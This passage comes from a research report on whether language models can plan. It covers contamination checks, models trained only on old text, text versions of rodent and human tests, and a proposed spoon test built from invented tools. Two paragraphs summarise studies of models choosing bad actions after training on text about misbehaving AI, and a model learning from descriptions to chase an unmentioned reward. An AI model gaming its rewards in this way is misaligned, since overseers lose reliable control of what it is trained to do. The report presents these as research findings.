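For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, Ruis and colleagues found answers to individual steps elsewhere in the sample, but the documents containing them had little influence. The influential documents often showed how to do the calculation. For questions about the slope of a line, the 100 most influential documents for the larger model always included code or mathematics for working out a slope. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, even when the numbers were different.

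This is good evidence that the models did not rely on stored answers to these questions, and it suggests that they had learned procedures, such as a routine that works for any two points on a line.

Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that their 5 million documents were only a sample, so the true sources might be rare pages outside it. They consider this unlikely, partly because the influential documents were obviously relevant. They also studied only three kinds of simple mathematics and left out the effects of fine-tuning. A spoon test might work differently because its answer is a single word attached to a well-known story. In that respect, answering it is more like recalling the height of Everest than calculating a slope.

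### How to look for exposure, and what each check misses

Developers usually look for contamination by searching the training data for text that matches a test item. They remove any document that shares, say, 13 consecutive words with the item. OpenAI did this for GPT-3, and for GPT-4 it looked for shared strings of 50 characters. Such a filter would catch a copy of the party prompt, but it would miss a sentence such as "The guests ate chocolate pudding with spoons from home, and you went hungry."

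Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much the filters miss. They searched the training data of Olmo 3, which its developers publish in full. The search covered all of the post-training data and a random 1 per cent of the pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes in total. They converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. They then had another language model judge whether the closest matches posed the same problem as a test item. Two programs that flatten a nested list, for example, count as duplicates even if they share hardly any code.

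They found such a duplicate for every test item in MBPP, a set of basic programming problems, and for 76 per cent of the harder problems from the competition site CodeForces. They then ran the published filters on these duplicates. The best filter caught 6.5 per cent of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3 per cent of the MBPP ones, and all the filters together caught 11 and 0.6 per cent. They also found plain copies of test items. At least 49.5 per cent of the test set for ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, was in the data for Olmo's training with rewards. The Olmo team has since corrected this.

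Spiesberger and colleagues also showed that such duplicates can raise scores on problems that have no duplicate in the training data. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half of MuSR, a set of reasoning problems in story form, and its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves. Training on text that merely resembled the problems barely changed accuracy. When only 4 in 10,000 training items were duplicates, which they estimate is the natural rate, accuracy on the half without duplicates still rose by 10 to 11 points. Accuracy on a different set of detective stories did not change, which suggests that the model had learned a routine specific to MuSR, though it scored close to chance on those stories.

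A model that has trained on a few dozen spoon problems may have a routine that also solves a new one, so writing a new problem for a planning test does not cancel the effects of exposure.

Searching the training text works only where developers publish their data. The judge in this study also missed about 30 per cent of the CodeForces cases in which the training text posed a more general problem that covered the test item. A search for descriptions of a paradigm would probably miss more, since a paragraph on crows in a psychology textbook doesn't look like a test item.

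A different check requires no access to the training data, only the probabilities that the model gives to texts. *Excess Separability* describes it. The order of items in a published test file is usually arbitrary, so a model that has never seen the file should not prefer that order to any other. The experimenter shuffles the items many times and counts how often a shuffled version is at least as probable as the published one:

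> p = (1 + number of shuffles at least as probable) / (1 + number of shuffles)

If none of 99 shuffles scores as high as the original order, p is 1/100, which is strong evidence that the model was trained on the file. But the method does not detect paraphrases, files in another format, or items that appeared separately in the training data. It is also little use for Tulving's story, which is a single item. You could shuffle the four objects in the party prompt, but they have only 24 possible orders, so p could never fall below 1/24, or about 0.04.

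Experimenters can also reword a test and see whether the score drops. A large drop may mean the model memorized the original wording, but a drop alone doesn't show contamination, because models can be sensitive to wording even in questions they have not memorized. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that rewording changes results in both directions.

### When the training data are secret

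For most leading models, outsiders can check for prior exposure only with the shuffling and rewording checks and by examining the model's own answers. An experimenter can ask the model to retell Tulving's story about the spoon and explain what the right choice would show. A detailed and correct answer proves exposure to the paradigm, but a wrong answer is much weaker evidence against it, because a model can have read a text without being able to recite it.

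Invented details are especially useful for checking whether a model has read about a test. A model could work out that a spoon is good for eating pudding, but it could hardly work out that a chicken company called Jones Foods had a part in its training. Anthropic now adds *canary strings*, unusual sequences of characters, to the transcripts it publishes, so that developers can find them and leave them out of training data. People who write new planning tests could do the same. But developers can only use the string to find copies that contain it, and a journalist who describes the test won't include it.

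Dates help a little, since a model can't have read a test in training if the test appeared after the training data ended. But Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) caution in *A Language Model from 1913* that a model's knowledge can effectively end at a different date from the one its developer reports. A new test may also closely resemble an old one.

### Can anyone make a naive model?

Instead of searching for exposure afterwards, researchers can try to prevent it, for example by filtering the training text. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) used filters to keep a model from learning hazardous biology, and the stricter filter removed 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents. A filter for the spoon test would have to remove far fewer documents, but it would have to find nearly all the relevant ones. *DETER* (2026) reports that a filter for medical text would leave 15 per cent of the medical documents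 in place at the setting that best balanced missed documents against wrongly removed ones. It also notes that a model quickly gets better at a subject when even a few documents pass the filter.

The relevant passage may also be short. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that models can learn from brief passages inside longer documents, so a filter that keeps or drops whole documents has to remove a lot of harmless text along with them. For the spoon test, this could mean dropping a whole textbook on child development because of one paragraph.

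#### Training on old text

If a model is trained only on text from before a suitable cut-off date, nobody has to find and remove the passages about a test. The right date depends on the test. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes language models trained on old Polish texts, lists earlier models with cut-off dates, including ChronoGPT, which has one version for each year from 1999 to 2024. The 2004 version's training data should not include Tulving's 2005 account. Excluding Blocksworld requires text from before about 1970, when AI researchers began using it. The banana-and-box problem needs an even earlier cut-off, because Köhler's book on his chimpanzees came out in English in 1925.

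In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present a model with 13 billion weights, trained on English text from before 1931. Luo and colleagues built TypewriterLM, which has 7 billion weights and a cut-off in 1913, early enough to exclude Köhler's book.

Some text from after the cutoff date still gets into the training data. An earlier version of talkie, when asked who was president of the United States in 1936, named Franklin Roosevelt and listed his laws. The 13-billion-parameter version has also learned something about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues traced some of TypewriterLM's leaks to journals and other series that began before 1913 and continued long afterwards. The library records gave only the year each series began, so later volumes got in too. The model learned about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 from one such volume.

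Luo and colleagues asked five of these models about historical events. Even with lenient marking, the models gave correct accounts of at most 0.9 per cent of the events after their cut-off. But with strict marking, TypewriterLM gave correct accounts of only 6.2 per cent of the events before its cut-off, so it might well fail to recall later events even if they were in its training data.

Post-training can reintroduce knowledge that the cut-off removed. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers and trained talkie on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. If a modern judge prefers answers in which people pack sensibly, the model may learn some of what the judge has read about packing. Luo and colleagues tried to prevent this by taking every answer in their training examples from pre-1913 texts, although modern models helped to write and select the examples.

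The largest difficulty is that the models are weak. On a multiple-choice test of school science, talkie got 56 per cent right and TypewriterLM 43 per cent. The modern model Qwen3-4B, which has less than a third as many weights as talkie, got 77 per cent. Levine and colleagues also tested whether models trained on the old text could program in Python, which did not exist in 1930. Given some example programs, these models wrote only one-line programs and small changes to the examples. If such a model failed a spoon test, you wouldn't know whether it couldn't plan or couldn't follow the question. The test's wording would also have to suit the period of the model's training text. When Luo and colleagues had everyday common-sense questions rewritten in old-fashioned prose, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36 to 40 per cent, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 66 to 54.

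Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) warn in *Time Machine Experiments* that telling a modern model to pretend it is 1930 does not reliably remove its later knowledge. They also point out that no available model differs from a date-limited one only in its cut-off. Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of talkie with the same design and amount of computation, but on web text. The twins' training texts differ in thousands of subjects. They also differ in quality, because machines transcribed the old pages from scans and made many errors. If the modern twin did better on a spoon test, its exposure to Tulving would be only one of many possible reasons.

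#### Two models that differ in one thing

The cleanest design would train two models from scratch on the same text, except that only one of them reads descriptions of the paradigm. The experimenter would then give both models the published test and new problems of the same kind. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that the scores were:

| | Published test | New problems |
|---|---|---|
| Model that read the descriptions | 90% | 60% |
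| Model that did not | 65% | 60% |

Reading about the test would then have added 25 points on the published version and none on the new one, as you would expect from task recall. If the first model also gained on the new problems, it would have learned something more general from the descriptions, such as the lesson about tools and snacks. Neither result would show whether the second model's 65 per cent came from a learned routine or from planning.

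Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, built models in this way, though to test whether training on text about badly behaved AI makes a model behave badly. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), changing only the text about AI. Asked to choose between a good and a bad action, the model with ordinary training text chose the bad one 45 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for a model trained without most of the text about AI and 9 per cent for one trained with extra documents about well-behaved AI. The extra documents also reduced bad choices from 40 to 6 per cent on questions they did not directly address.

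Each model took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a chip widely used for AI, or less than a day on a thousand of them. A well-funded group could afford that, but the models are small by current standards. If neither model in a pair could pass the spoon test, the comparison would be worthless.

A version that uses fine-tuning takes less compute, and Berglund and colleagues have tried it. They trained two copies of a small model on the same texts, except that one copy's texts left out the descriptions of Pangolin. They then rewarded both copies for writing positive film reviews, and gave a much larger reward that the prompt never mentioned for writing in German. After 500 training steps, the copy trained on the descriptions was answering in German 88 per cent of the time. The other copy never found the larger reward. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) likewise compares a model trained on descriptions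 of behaviour with a control model that was not trained on them.

No published study appears to have used any of these methods to test planning. Luo and colleagues tested language, science and instruction-following. Levine and colleagues added arithmetic and programming, and Tice and colleagues measured behaviour and general ability.

With fine-tuning, both copies start from a model that may already have been trained on Tulving's description of the spoon test, so that test would be a poor choice. An experimenter could instead invent a planning test, as Cook and colleagues invented their programs, and fine-tune only one copy on a description of it. The other copy would have no information about the test, though it would still have any routine for packing bags it had already learned.

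## What happens when classic animal tests are given to language models unchanged?

Most researchers who give animal tests to language models have not tried to control for what the models had read. They take a well-known experiment, describe the apparatus in text, and compare the model's score with the animals' scores or with chance. The best models now do about as well as rats and mice on some standard tests. But few of these tests require planning, and converting them to text often changes what they measure.

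### Nine rodent tests as text

*CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) contains text versions of nine laboratory tests for rats and mice. Each test is a map made of keyboard characters, with an arrow showing the model's position and direction. The model can step forward, turn left, turn right or stay put. It sends up to eight actions at a time, then sees the new map and any reward or penalty, and can keep notes of up to 500 characters. The instructions are the same for all nine tests and don't mention the goal, so the model has to find out what brings reward.

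Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the thirteen models in the study, with an average success rate of 86.7 per cent. Three other commercial models scored between 81 and 83 per cent. The best model with downloadable weights, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 68.0 per cent, and a program that acted at random scored 38.0 per cent. The reference figure for rodents was 78.9 per cent.

Each model took every test in three forms: a full map, a cropped map centred on the model, and a rough first-person view. Most of the commercial models had ten trials per test in each form. Bugaud took each model's score on its best form of each test and averaged the nine scores. Opus 4.7's average therefore corresponds to 78 successes in 90 trials, and the rodent figure to 71.

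Taking the best score from three forms of a test raises the result even when the form makes no difference. With ten trials in each form, a model that would succeed 70 per cent of the time in all three would average about 82 per cent in its best one. According to Bugaud, using only the full map lowers scores by roughly 5 to 15 points. That would put Opus 4.7 between 72 and 82 per cent, so it is unclear whether it would outperform the rodents.

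Bugaud estimated the rodent figure from published learning curves, without testing any animals, by judging how often trained animals would have met a pass mark suited to the text version. For one test, the estimate of 70 per cent comes from rats that had exercised, while sedentary rats reached about 53 per cent. The animals had also trained for at least four sessions, whereas the models started without practice.

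Small changes to the set-up greatly affected the scores of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the only model on which Bugaud tried them. It scored 57 per cent when the prompt kept only the most recent observation and action, and 20 per cent when the model could send 16 actions at a time. Some of this difference is probably noise, because each setting had only 15 trials per test. Under what appear to be identical default settings, the model scored 31 per cent in one comparison and 47 per cent in another. Bugaud concludes that the scores describe a model together with its interface, which seems right.

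### Which of the nine need planning?

Bugaud does not present any of the nine as a planning test. The labels are spatial learning, navigation, working memory and three types of learning from reward or punishment. Each test also has a fairly obvious solution that does not involve comparing the consequences of different actions:

| Test | What the subject has to do | A way to succeed without planning |
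|---|---|---|
| Operant chamber | Press the correct one of two levers | Repeat what brought reward |
| Shuttle box | Cross to the other side when a signal warns of a shock | Move whenever the signal appears |
| Conditioned place preference | Spend more time in the chamber where rewards came | Return to where rewards came |
| T-maze | Turn into the arm with the reward | Repeat the rewarded turn |
| Delayed non-match to sample | See a symbol, wait, then choose a different one | Remember the symbol and apply the rule |
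| Radial arm maze | Collect rewards from four of eight arms without revisiting any | Go round the arms in order |
| Barnes maze | Find the one escape hole among decoys | Return to the remembered hole |
| Star maze | Take the right corridors to the goal | Repeat a route that worked |
| Morris water maze | Swim to a hidden platform from various starting points | Head for the platform's symbol on the map |

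A simple reward-learning program succeeded in 98 per cent of operant chamber trials and every shuttle box trial, but it failed every spatial maze.

The last three tests in the table come closest to planning, because an animal that starts from an unfamiliar point may have to work out a route to a place it remembers. In the water maze, a rat cannot see the platform and has to remember where it is, but the text map shows the platform as a symbol. Bugaud acknowledges this and reports that a program that finds the symbol and computes a route to it solves the water maze every time. Reading a route off a map can require planning when walls are in the way, but the water maze is an open pool, so a model only has to move towards the symbol. The goal is also visible in the star maze.

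Text versions of human tests have the same problem. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, gave 54 models text versions of 13 psychological tests, none of which tests planning. One was a memory test in which people hear a list of 16 words several times and repeat what they remember. The models recalled 13.5 words on the first attempt, compared with 7.2 for people, and did not improve with repetition. These results are weak evidence about memory because the list stayed in the prompt, where the models could look up the words.

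Models differed most in the radial arm maze, where the best downloadable model succeeded in 10 per cent of trials and Opus 4.7 in all of them. This is progress in keeping track of what has already happened, but a model can succeed without planning by visiting the arms in order. The difference was reversed in the shuttle box, where most of the commercial models scored only 10 to 40 per cent and the older Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 95. Bugaud suggests that the newer models are more cautious about acting when rewards are unpredictable, but did not test this.

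### Were the mazes new to the models?

Any large model has probably read about the radial arm maze and lever-pressing, because psychologists have written about the maze since 1976 and about lever-pressing since the 1930s. This weakens Bugaud's comparison of the model's situation to that of a rodent in an unfamiliar apparatus. The prompt also begins "You are an embodied agent placed in a behavioral experiment", followed by an instruction to maximize reward and advice to repeat whatever brings it, keep track of position and plan efficiently.

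A model that recognizes eight arms around a centre as a radial arm maze may also know that going back into an arm is a mistake. It would still have to find out which four arms hold the rewards. Reading about a test could therefore teach a model the rules and a good strategy, but not the answer to a particular instance.

The paper reports no check of whether the models recognized the tests. An experimenter could easily check by showing a model the map and asking what it is, and the answer can be informative. In an example from *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model had chosen between small sums of money now and 20 cents in four weeks. When a user asked how it had arrived at its answers, it called the prompt "a classic experiment in economics and psychology", described how impatient people usually are in such experiments, and said it had aimed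 for a believable human response. A model's explanation of its own answer may be wrong, but this one is good evidence that the model had read about the experiment.

### A test that got harder in the animals' version

In *Position*, Rane and colleagues tested GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, on transitive inference. This means concluding from "A is bigger than B" and "B is bigger than C" that A is bigger than C. The study shows how much a result can depend on whether the test uses ordinary language, although transitive inference is not planning.

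GPT-4o answered the simplest questions correctly every time. With a chain of seven items, it answered 97 per cent correctly when the items were animals in their true order of size and 92 per cent when they were random strings of characters. When the prompt reversed the animals' sizes, it answered 78 per cent correctly.

Rats and wasps can't be told an order in words, so psychologists teach it to them one pair at a time. Rane and colleagues did the same with GPT-4o, using seven words with no natural order, labelled A to G here. The model saw two neighbouring words, chose one, and was told whether it was right. A was correct when paired with B, B was correct when paired with C, and so on. GPT-4o had ten trials with each of the six pairs and learned them within three to five trials.

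The test then used pairs that GPT-4o had never seen together, such as B and F. Each of these words had been right in one pair and wrong in another, so remembering which words were usually right would not help. GPT-4o got 40 per cent right, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

GPT-4o may have had a routine for questions phrased as comparisons, possibly learned from the many logic exercises on the internet, that didn't apply without the word "bigger". Or it may have been able to work out the order but treated the pairs as six unrelated rules, because the training trials required nothing more. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Passing would have been ambiguous too, because psychologists have models that explain animals' success at this task through association alone.

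### Rooms, doors and money

A better test of planning changes something after the subject has learned its way around. In the 1940s the psychologist Edward Tolman used rats' ability to find shortcuts as evidence that they had learned the layout of a maze instead of a fixed sequence of turns. In *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval*, Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023) gave eight language models problems based on this tradition.

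In one prompt, a lobby leads to rooms 1 and 2. Room 1 leads to room 3 and then to room 5, which holds 10 dollars. Room 2 leads to room 4 and then to room 6, which holds 50 dollars, so the best choice from the lobby is room 2. In one follow-up, the subject is suddenly in room 3, walks on to room 5, and finds 100 dollars there. It then finds that room 6 still holds 50 dollars. The best choice from the lobby is now room 1.

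A subject that relies on stored values would get this wrong because, under Lind's rules, the value of choosing room 1 changes only when the subject chooses it again, and it has not done so since the money changed. A planner can choose correctly by combining the new amount with what it knows about the doors. Another follow-up leaves the money where it was and swaps the doors, so that room 3 leads to room 6 and room 4 leads to room 5. Again the subject has to change its choice without having tried the new route.

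GPT-4 did best of the eight models overall, but its scores fell as routes got longer. It averaged 99 per cent when the goal was one step away, 82 per cent at two steps and 55 per cent at three. It scored 67 per cent after changes to the rewards and 60 per cent after changes to the doors. On one problem with densely connected rooms, it failed all 30 attempts at the least random setting and never exceeded 10 per cent at the others. More than a fifth of its four-step plans used connections that did not exist, even though it could list the real ones when asked.

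Momennejad and colleagues think GPT-4 succeeded mainly when the prompt explicitly stated the whole route. It scored lower on a branching layout of seven rooms than on one with twelve rooms in parallel lines, so the number of rooms cannot fully explain its scores.

They also took more care than most to use tests that GPT-4 was unlikely to have seen. They avoided two collections of test problems published before GPT-4. Instead, they chose experiments that people had done with pictures or videos, and wrote what they believe were the first text versions. They then gave GPT-4 a reference to a figure in one of the original papers and asked it to explain the experiment and draw the map. It failed, and they concluded that there was little or no chance of contamination.

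I think the check shows only that the wording was probably new to GPT-4, since failing to reproduce a text is weak evidence of not having read it. Many psychology textbooks describe the idea of blocking a path or moving a reward. Prior exposure could explain a success, so it matters less for a model that mostly failed. It would matter if a current model passed, especially as the prompts have been public for several years.

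Other models from that period also did badly on mazes. Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues (2024), in *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?*, showed models a roundabout route as a series of text maps, then asked them to find a shorter one. The best model scored 26.6 out of 100 on a measure that gives full marks only for the shortest path. Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024), in *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, had three models move around a simulated 3D arena in 40 tasks based on animal experiments. The models scored close to zero on most of the harder tasks, which involved hidden objects and simple tools. Children aged six to ten scored much higher. But the models often nearly lined up with a reward and then missed it, so clumsy controls may explain some of the failures.

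### The Tower of London

The Tower of London is a planning test for people, published in 1982. The subject tries to match a target arrangement by moving coloured balls between three pegs in as few moves as possible. The pegs hold at most three, two and one balls, and only the top ball on a peg can move.

In *Analiza kognitivnih zmogljivosti LLM*, Žužek and Gams (2025) gave five models seven such problems in text form, each needing two to seven moves. An answer counted only if it reached the target in the fewest possible moves. Grok-3 did best, with 17 of 21 attempts correct, followed by DeepSeek V3 with 14. The smallest model, Mistral 12B, got 7. No model solved the seven-move problem. Žužek and Gams ran the tests in April 2025 and already call the results partly out of date.

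Requiring the shortest solution seems to answer a worry about Blocksworld, where GPT-4's six-move plan could have come from a routine of taking every stack apart and rebuilding it. It does not always do so. In one of the five-move problems, red sits on green on the first peg and blue is on the second. The target has all three on the first peg, with red at the bottom, green in the middle and blue on top. A model can clear the first peg and then add the balls in order from the bottom:

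1. Move red to the third peg.
2. Move green onto blue.
3. Move red back to the first peg.
4. Move green onto red.
5. Move blue onto green.

This is the shortest solution, and it needs no comparison of alternatives.

Exposure is also a more serious problem here than in Blocksworld. Three balls can occupy these pegs in only 36 ways, which gives 36 × 35 = 1,260 possible problems, few enough that a model could in principle have memorized all the answers. Žužek and Gams do not report checking for this.

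### Has anyone given a model the spoon test?

No published study appears to have given a language model the spoon test, the task in which apes save a tool for later, or the task in which ravens keep a token to exchange. The party prompt at the start of this report is therefore only an illustration.

*ToolDex* (2026) tests a related ability by asking models to look at a scene and name a tool that would do a given job, such as stirring coffee. The best models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra, named the right tool 80 per cent of the time. Unlike in the spoon test, the model is given the job when it chooses the tool, so it only has to know what tools are for.

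*Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) adapts the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one treat now or wait for a larger reward. The model has to keep waiting minute by minute. Like the spoon test, this task involves a future reward, but the subject already knows what to do, and the hard part is doing it.

### The four requirements for animal tests

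The table applies Redshaw and Suddendorf's four requirements to the main studies. A single trial is easier to arrange with a model than with an ape, because every new conversation is a first trial and an experimenter can run as many as the budget allows. It is harder to separate the choice from the problem, because the prompt's description of the problem usually remains in the model's context when it chooses.

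| Study | Single trial | New problem | Choice made away from the problem | Several domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CheeseBench* | No, repeated trials with rewards | Famous tests, no check for recognition | No, the map is in view | Yes, but few tests that could involve planning |
| Transitive inference in *Position* | No, 60 training trials before the animal-style test | New pairs of words in a well-known type of test | No, earlier trials stay in the prompt | No |
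| CogEval, by Momennejad and colleagues | Yes, repeated runs without feedback | New wording, well-known type of test | No, the layout stays in the prompt | Yes, rooms, social ties and objects |
| Tower of London, by Žužek and Gams | Yes, separate sessions | Published test, no check for exposure | No, the pegs and target are in the prompt | No |

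## How is a new variant of a planning test built?

A famous experiment rewritten as text usually keeps the same answer, so a model that has read about the experiment can still recall what to do. To prevent this, an experimenter has to change something that affects the solution. The change can be as small as new names or as large as a different problem, and each change rules out some explanations for success other than planning but leaves others.

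### From new names to a new problem

The table applies five changes to the party prompt, where the right answer was the spoon.

| What changes | Example | What can no longer explain a success | What still can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | The spoon becomes a "dorrel" and the pudding becomes "melk" | Links between words, such as "spoon" and "pudding" | Recognizing the story by its structure, or a learned routine |
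| Instance | The hosts serve walnuts, and one of the objects is a nutcracker | A stored answer to the published item | A learned routine, such as naming the object that goes with the activity |
| Goal | Same party, same objects, but you want to draw the guests | A link between the scene and "spoon" | The same routine |
| One rule | The hosts now hand out spoons, but guests must write their names on a card and there is nothing to write with | Recall of the published answer, which is now wrong | A routine that looks for whatever is missing |
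| Whole structure | You have no spoon, but neighbours on the way will swap some objects for others | Routines that match an object to an activity | A routine for problems about swapping |

An *obfuscated task* is a task whose names have been replaced with meaningless strings but whose rules are unchanged. Blocksworld can be obfuscated because its prompts already state all the rules. The party prompt is unsuitable because solving it requires knowing what spoons are for. If "spoon" becomes "dorrel", even a perfect planner can't solve the task unless the prompt explains that people eat melk with dorrels, and that explanation nearly reveals the answer.

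A model may also recognize a task without being told its name. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are collections of puzzles about coloured grids, which models usually receive as grids of numbers. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs these tests, gave some of the puzzles to Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think without mentioning ARC or explaining which number stood for which colour. The model still treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning trace, as ARC does. The foundation's report on its next test, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), concludes that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material.

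New instances do little to prevent a model from solving the test with a learned routine, as the fine-tuning experiment with MuSR showed. Changing the goal is an easy way to check whether the scene alone prompts the answer, since nearly every word of the prompt can stay the same.

Changing one rule goes further because the old solution may stop working. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* describes how Melanie Mitchell and Martha Lewis did this with letter puzzles. A typical puzzle asks what pqrs should become if abc becomes abd. In one variant, they gave a new alphabet with some letters moved, so the next letter was not always the usual one. In another, they replaced the letters with symbols such as % and &, which changes the names but keeps the idea of an ordered list. People did about as well as before on both variants, but the GPT models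 did substantially worse.

Changing the structure of a test does the most to remove any advantage a model has from reading about the original. But the further a variant moves from the original, the harder it is to say that both measure the same ability, and the model may also have a routine for the new structure.

### When the familiar answer is wrong

A *conflict variant* is a familiar task altered so that the familiar answer is wrong. One example is the party where the hosts hand out spoons. A model that recalls Tulving's story will take the spoon, while a model that works out what will happen at the door will take the pencil.

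The conflict variant separates recall from planning better than a merely unfamiliar task does. Suppose the experimenter replaces everything in the party prompt with strange words, and the model then chooses correctly a quarter of the time, as it would by guessing among four objects. It may have had only a stored answer, which the new words made useless, or it may be able to plan but have lost track of the words. Both explanations predict the same scattered errors. In the conflict variant, however, a confused model should take the spoon about a quarter of the time, while a recalling model should take it nearly always. A confused model would have only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of choosing the spoon five times in a row.

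Child psychologists have used the same idea. Mitchell recounts a 2007 experiment in which infants watched one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push it down, and then mostly reached for the helper. Another group noticed that the climber bounced up and down after the helper pushed it to the top. They moved the bounce to the scene with the other puppet, so that an infant who liked helpers and an infant who liked bounces would choose different puppets. The infants tended to choose the puppet from the scene with the bounce. The 2007 study's first author replied that other small changes in the new scenes might have hidden what the climber was trying to do. In 2024, a replication across 37 laboratories found no clear preference for the helper.

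That reply applies to language models too. A model may take the spoon because it gave little weight to the sentence about the hosts or treated it as a mistake. The error shows that the familiar version influenced the choice, but not that the model can't plan.

A correct answer can also be misleading, because a model that has practised on many altered puzzles may have learned to reject any answer that looks familiar. Testers can check for this by mixing altered and unaltered versions and counting how often the model gets both members of a pair right. A model that always takes the spoon gets half of the prompts right but never both in a pair. The same is true of a model that always avoids the spoon and happens to find the pencil.

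### Controls

A failure on a new variant means little if the variant has no solution. If the problem has explicit rules, a program can check whether a solution exists. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, used a search that tries every plan with one action, then every plan with two, and so on, so the first solution it finds is the shortest. They generated 200 problems in each of seven domains and kept only those that the search solved within a fixed budget, which left 126 in Blocksworld. A second program carried out each of the model's plans step by step to check whether it reached the goal. This selection favours problems with short solutions, so the scores may not hold for problems with long ones.

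The original and the variant should also be equally hard. Debnath and colleagues renamed more and more of the words that describe the blocks, such as "on-table", but kept the rules, so the shortest plans stayed the same. The share of valid plans still fell from 67.5 to 40.0 per cent. The new words could explain this fall by making the problems harder to read, even though solving them required no more searching. The model increasingly wrote badly formed actions, or actions that the rules did not allow at that point, as a planner might if it kept mixing up unfamiliar words. Testing people on both versions, as Mitchell and Lewis did with their alphabets, helps to check whether the versions are equally hard, though strings that people read easily may still split awkwardly into the tokens that a model receives.

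A third control checks whether the model understood the rules. The experimenter can ask what a single action would do, without asking the model to choose one. If the model gets this wrong, its failure on the whole problem isn't evidence about whether it can plan. The question belongs in a separate conversation, since answering it could teach the model part of the solution.

Finally, the experimenter can ask the model whether it knows the task, but only after it has chosen, because the question might prompt recall. As with Tulving's story, a correct retelling shows that the model knows the task, but any other answer leaves the question open.

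Checking how the model arrived at its answer is also useful. Mitchell's essay reports that her group asked reasoning models to solve simple ARC-style puzzles and state the rule they had used. When the models' grids were correct, the stated rule was the intended one about 70 per cent of the time, compared with about 90 per cent for people. In the remaining cases, the models gave a wrong rule or one that fitted the examples but missed the idea of the puzzle. Scoring only the grids would have counted these cases as the same kind of success as those where the model stated the intended rule.

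### A spoon test with invented tools

A text version of the crow experiment can put these ideas together. It has three invented tools, three invented devices and a snack. In each run, a program redraws which tool works on which device, so no published text can contain the answer. The simplest version might read:

> A dorrel opens a keeb, a vink opens a tulo and a plom opens a sarn. No other tool works on them. Last week you used a vink to get a cake out of a tulo. This morning you saw a sarn with a cake inside, but you had no tool with you. You are at home now and will go back to the sarn tomorrow. You may take one thing: a dorrel, a vink, a plom or a biscuit. You like cake much more than biscuits. Which do you take?

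The correct answer is the plom. Each tool is correct in ten of the 30 trials, so a model that always picks the same tool scores exactly ten, and one that picks a tool at random averages ten. Because the biscuit is never correct in these trials, the chance rate should be set at one in three, not one in four. *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* makes the same adjustment because its crows never chose the ball or the apple. Three of the four birds still scored above chance.

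It is better to draw last week's tool at random than to make it wrong in every trial. Making it always wrong would catch a model that repeats whatever worked last, but a model could then rule that tool out and guess between the other two, which would give it an average of 15. If the tool is drawn at random, it is right in about a third of the trials, and neither choosing it nor avoiding it helps.

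So far, the test rules out stored answers, word cues and fixed preferences. A model could still pass by *one-step lookup*, which means finding the sentence that mentions a sarn and a tool that opens it, and naming the tool. It would not have to work out what any tool would lead to. Because the tools are invented, the prompt had to state which one opens a sarn, and this made planning unnecessary.

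To fix this, the right tool has to follow only from several rules together:

> Every sarn, keeb and tulo has a dial with three marks in a circle: moon, star, leaf, and then moon again. A sarn opens only at the moon, a keeb at the star and a tulo at the leaf. You can use one tool, once. It turns the dial forward and then tries the lock. A dorrel turns the dial one mark, a vink two marks and a plom three. Last week you used a dorrel to get a cake out of a tulo. This morning you saw a keeb with a cake inside and its dial at the star. Overnight the dial will move forward one mark. You will go back tomorrow and may take one thing: a dorrel, a vink, a plom or a biscuit. You like cake much more than biscuits. Which do you take?

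By tomorrow the dial will have moved from the star to the leaf. A dorrel would turn it to the moon, and the keeb would stay shut. A vink would turn it to the star, and the keeb would open. A plom would turn it full circle, back to the leaf. The answer is the vink.

The program draws the overnight movement from one, two or three marks with equal probability, and redraws the other facts in the same way. As a result, a reader needs every fact to do better than guessing. A reader who ignores the overnight movement, for instance, would take the plom here, and would be right in only a third of all trials. A reader who misses where the dial started, which mark opens the keeb, or how far each tool turns the dial would also be right only a third of the time.

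The table compares four ways of choosing over 30 trials, with a pass mark of 20. The assumed error rate is one trial in ten for a model that plans or looks up the answer.

| Way of choosing | Average score, pairing stated | Chance of 20 or more | Average score, dial version | Chance of 20 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take any tool | 10 | 0.0002 | 10 | 0.0002 |
| Take the last rewarded tool | 10 | 0.0002 | 10 | 0.0002 |
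| One-step lookup | 27 | 0.9999 | 10 | 0.0002 |
| Planning | 27 | 0.9999 | 27 | 0.9999 |

The small probabilities come from the binomial distribution:

> P(X ≥ 20) = Σ C(30, k) × (1/3)ᵏ × (2/3)³⁰⁻ᵏ for k = 20 to 30 = 0.00019

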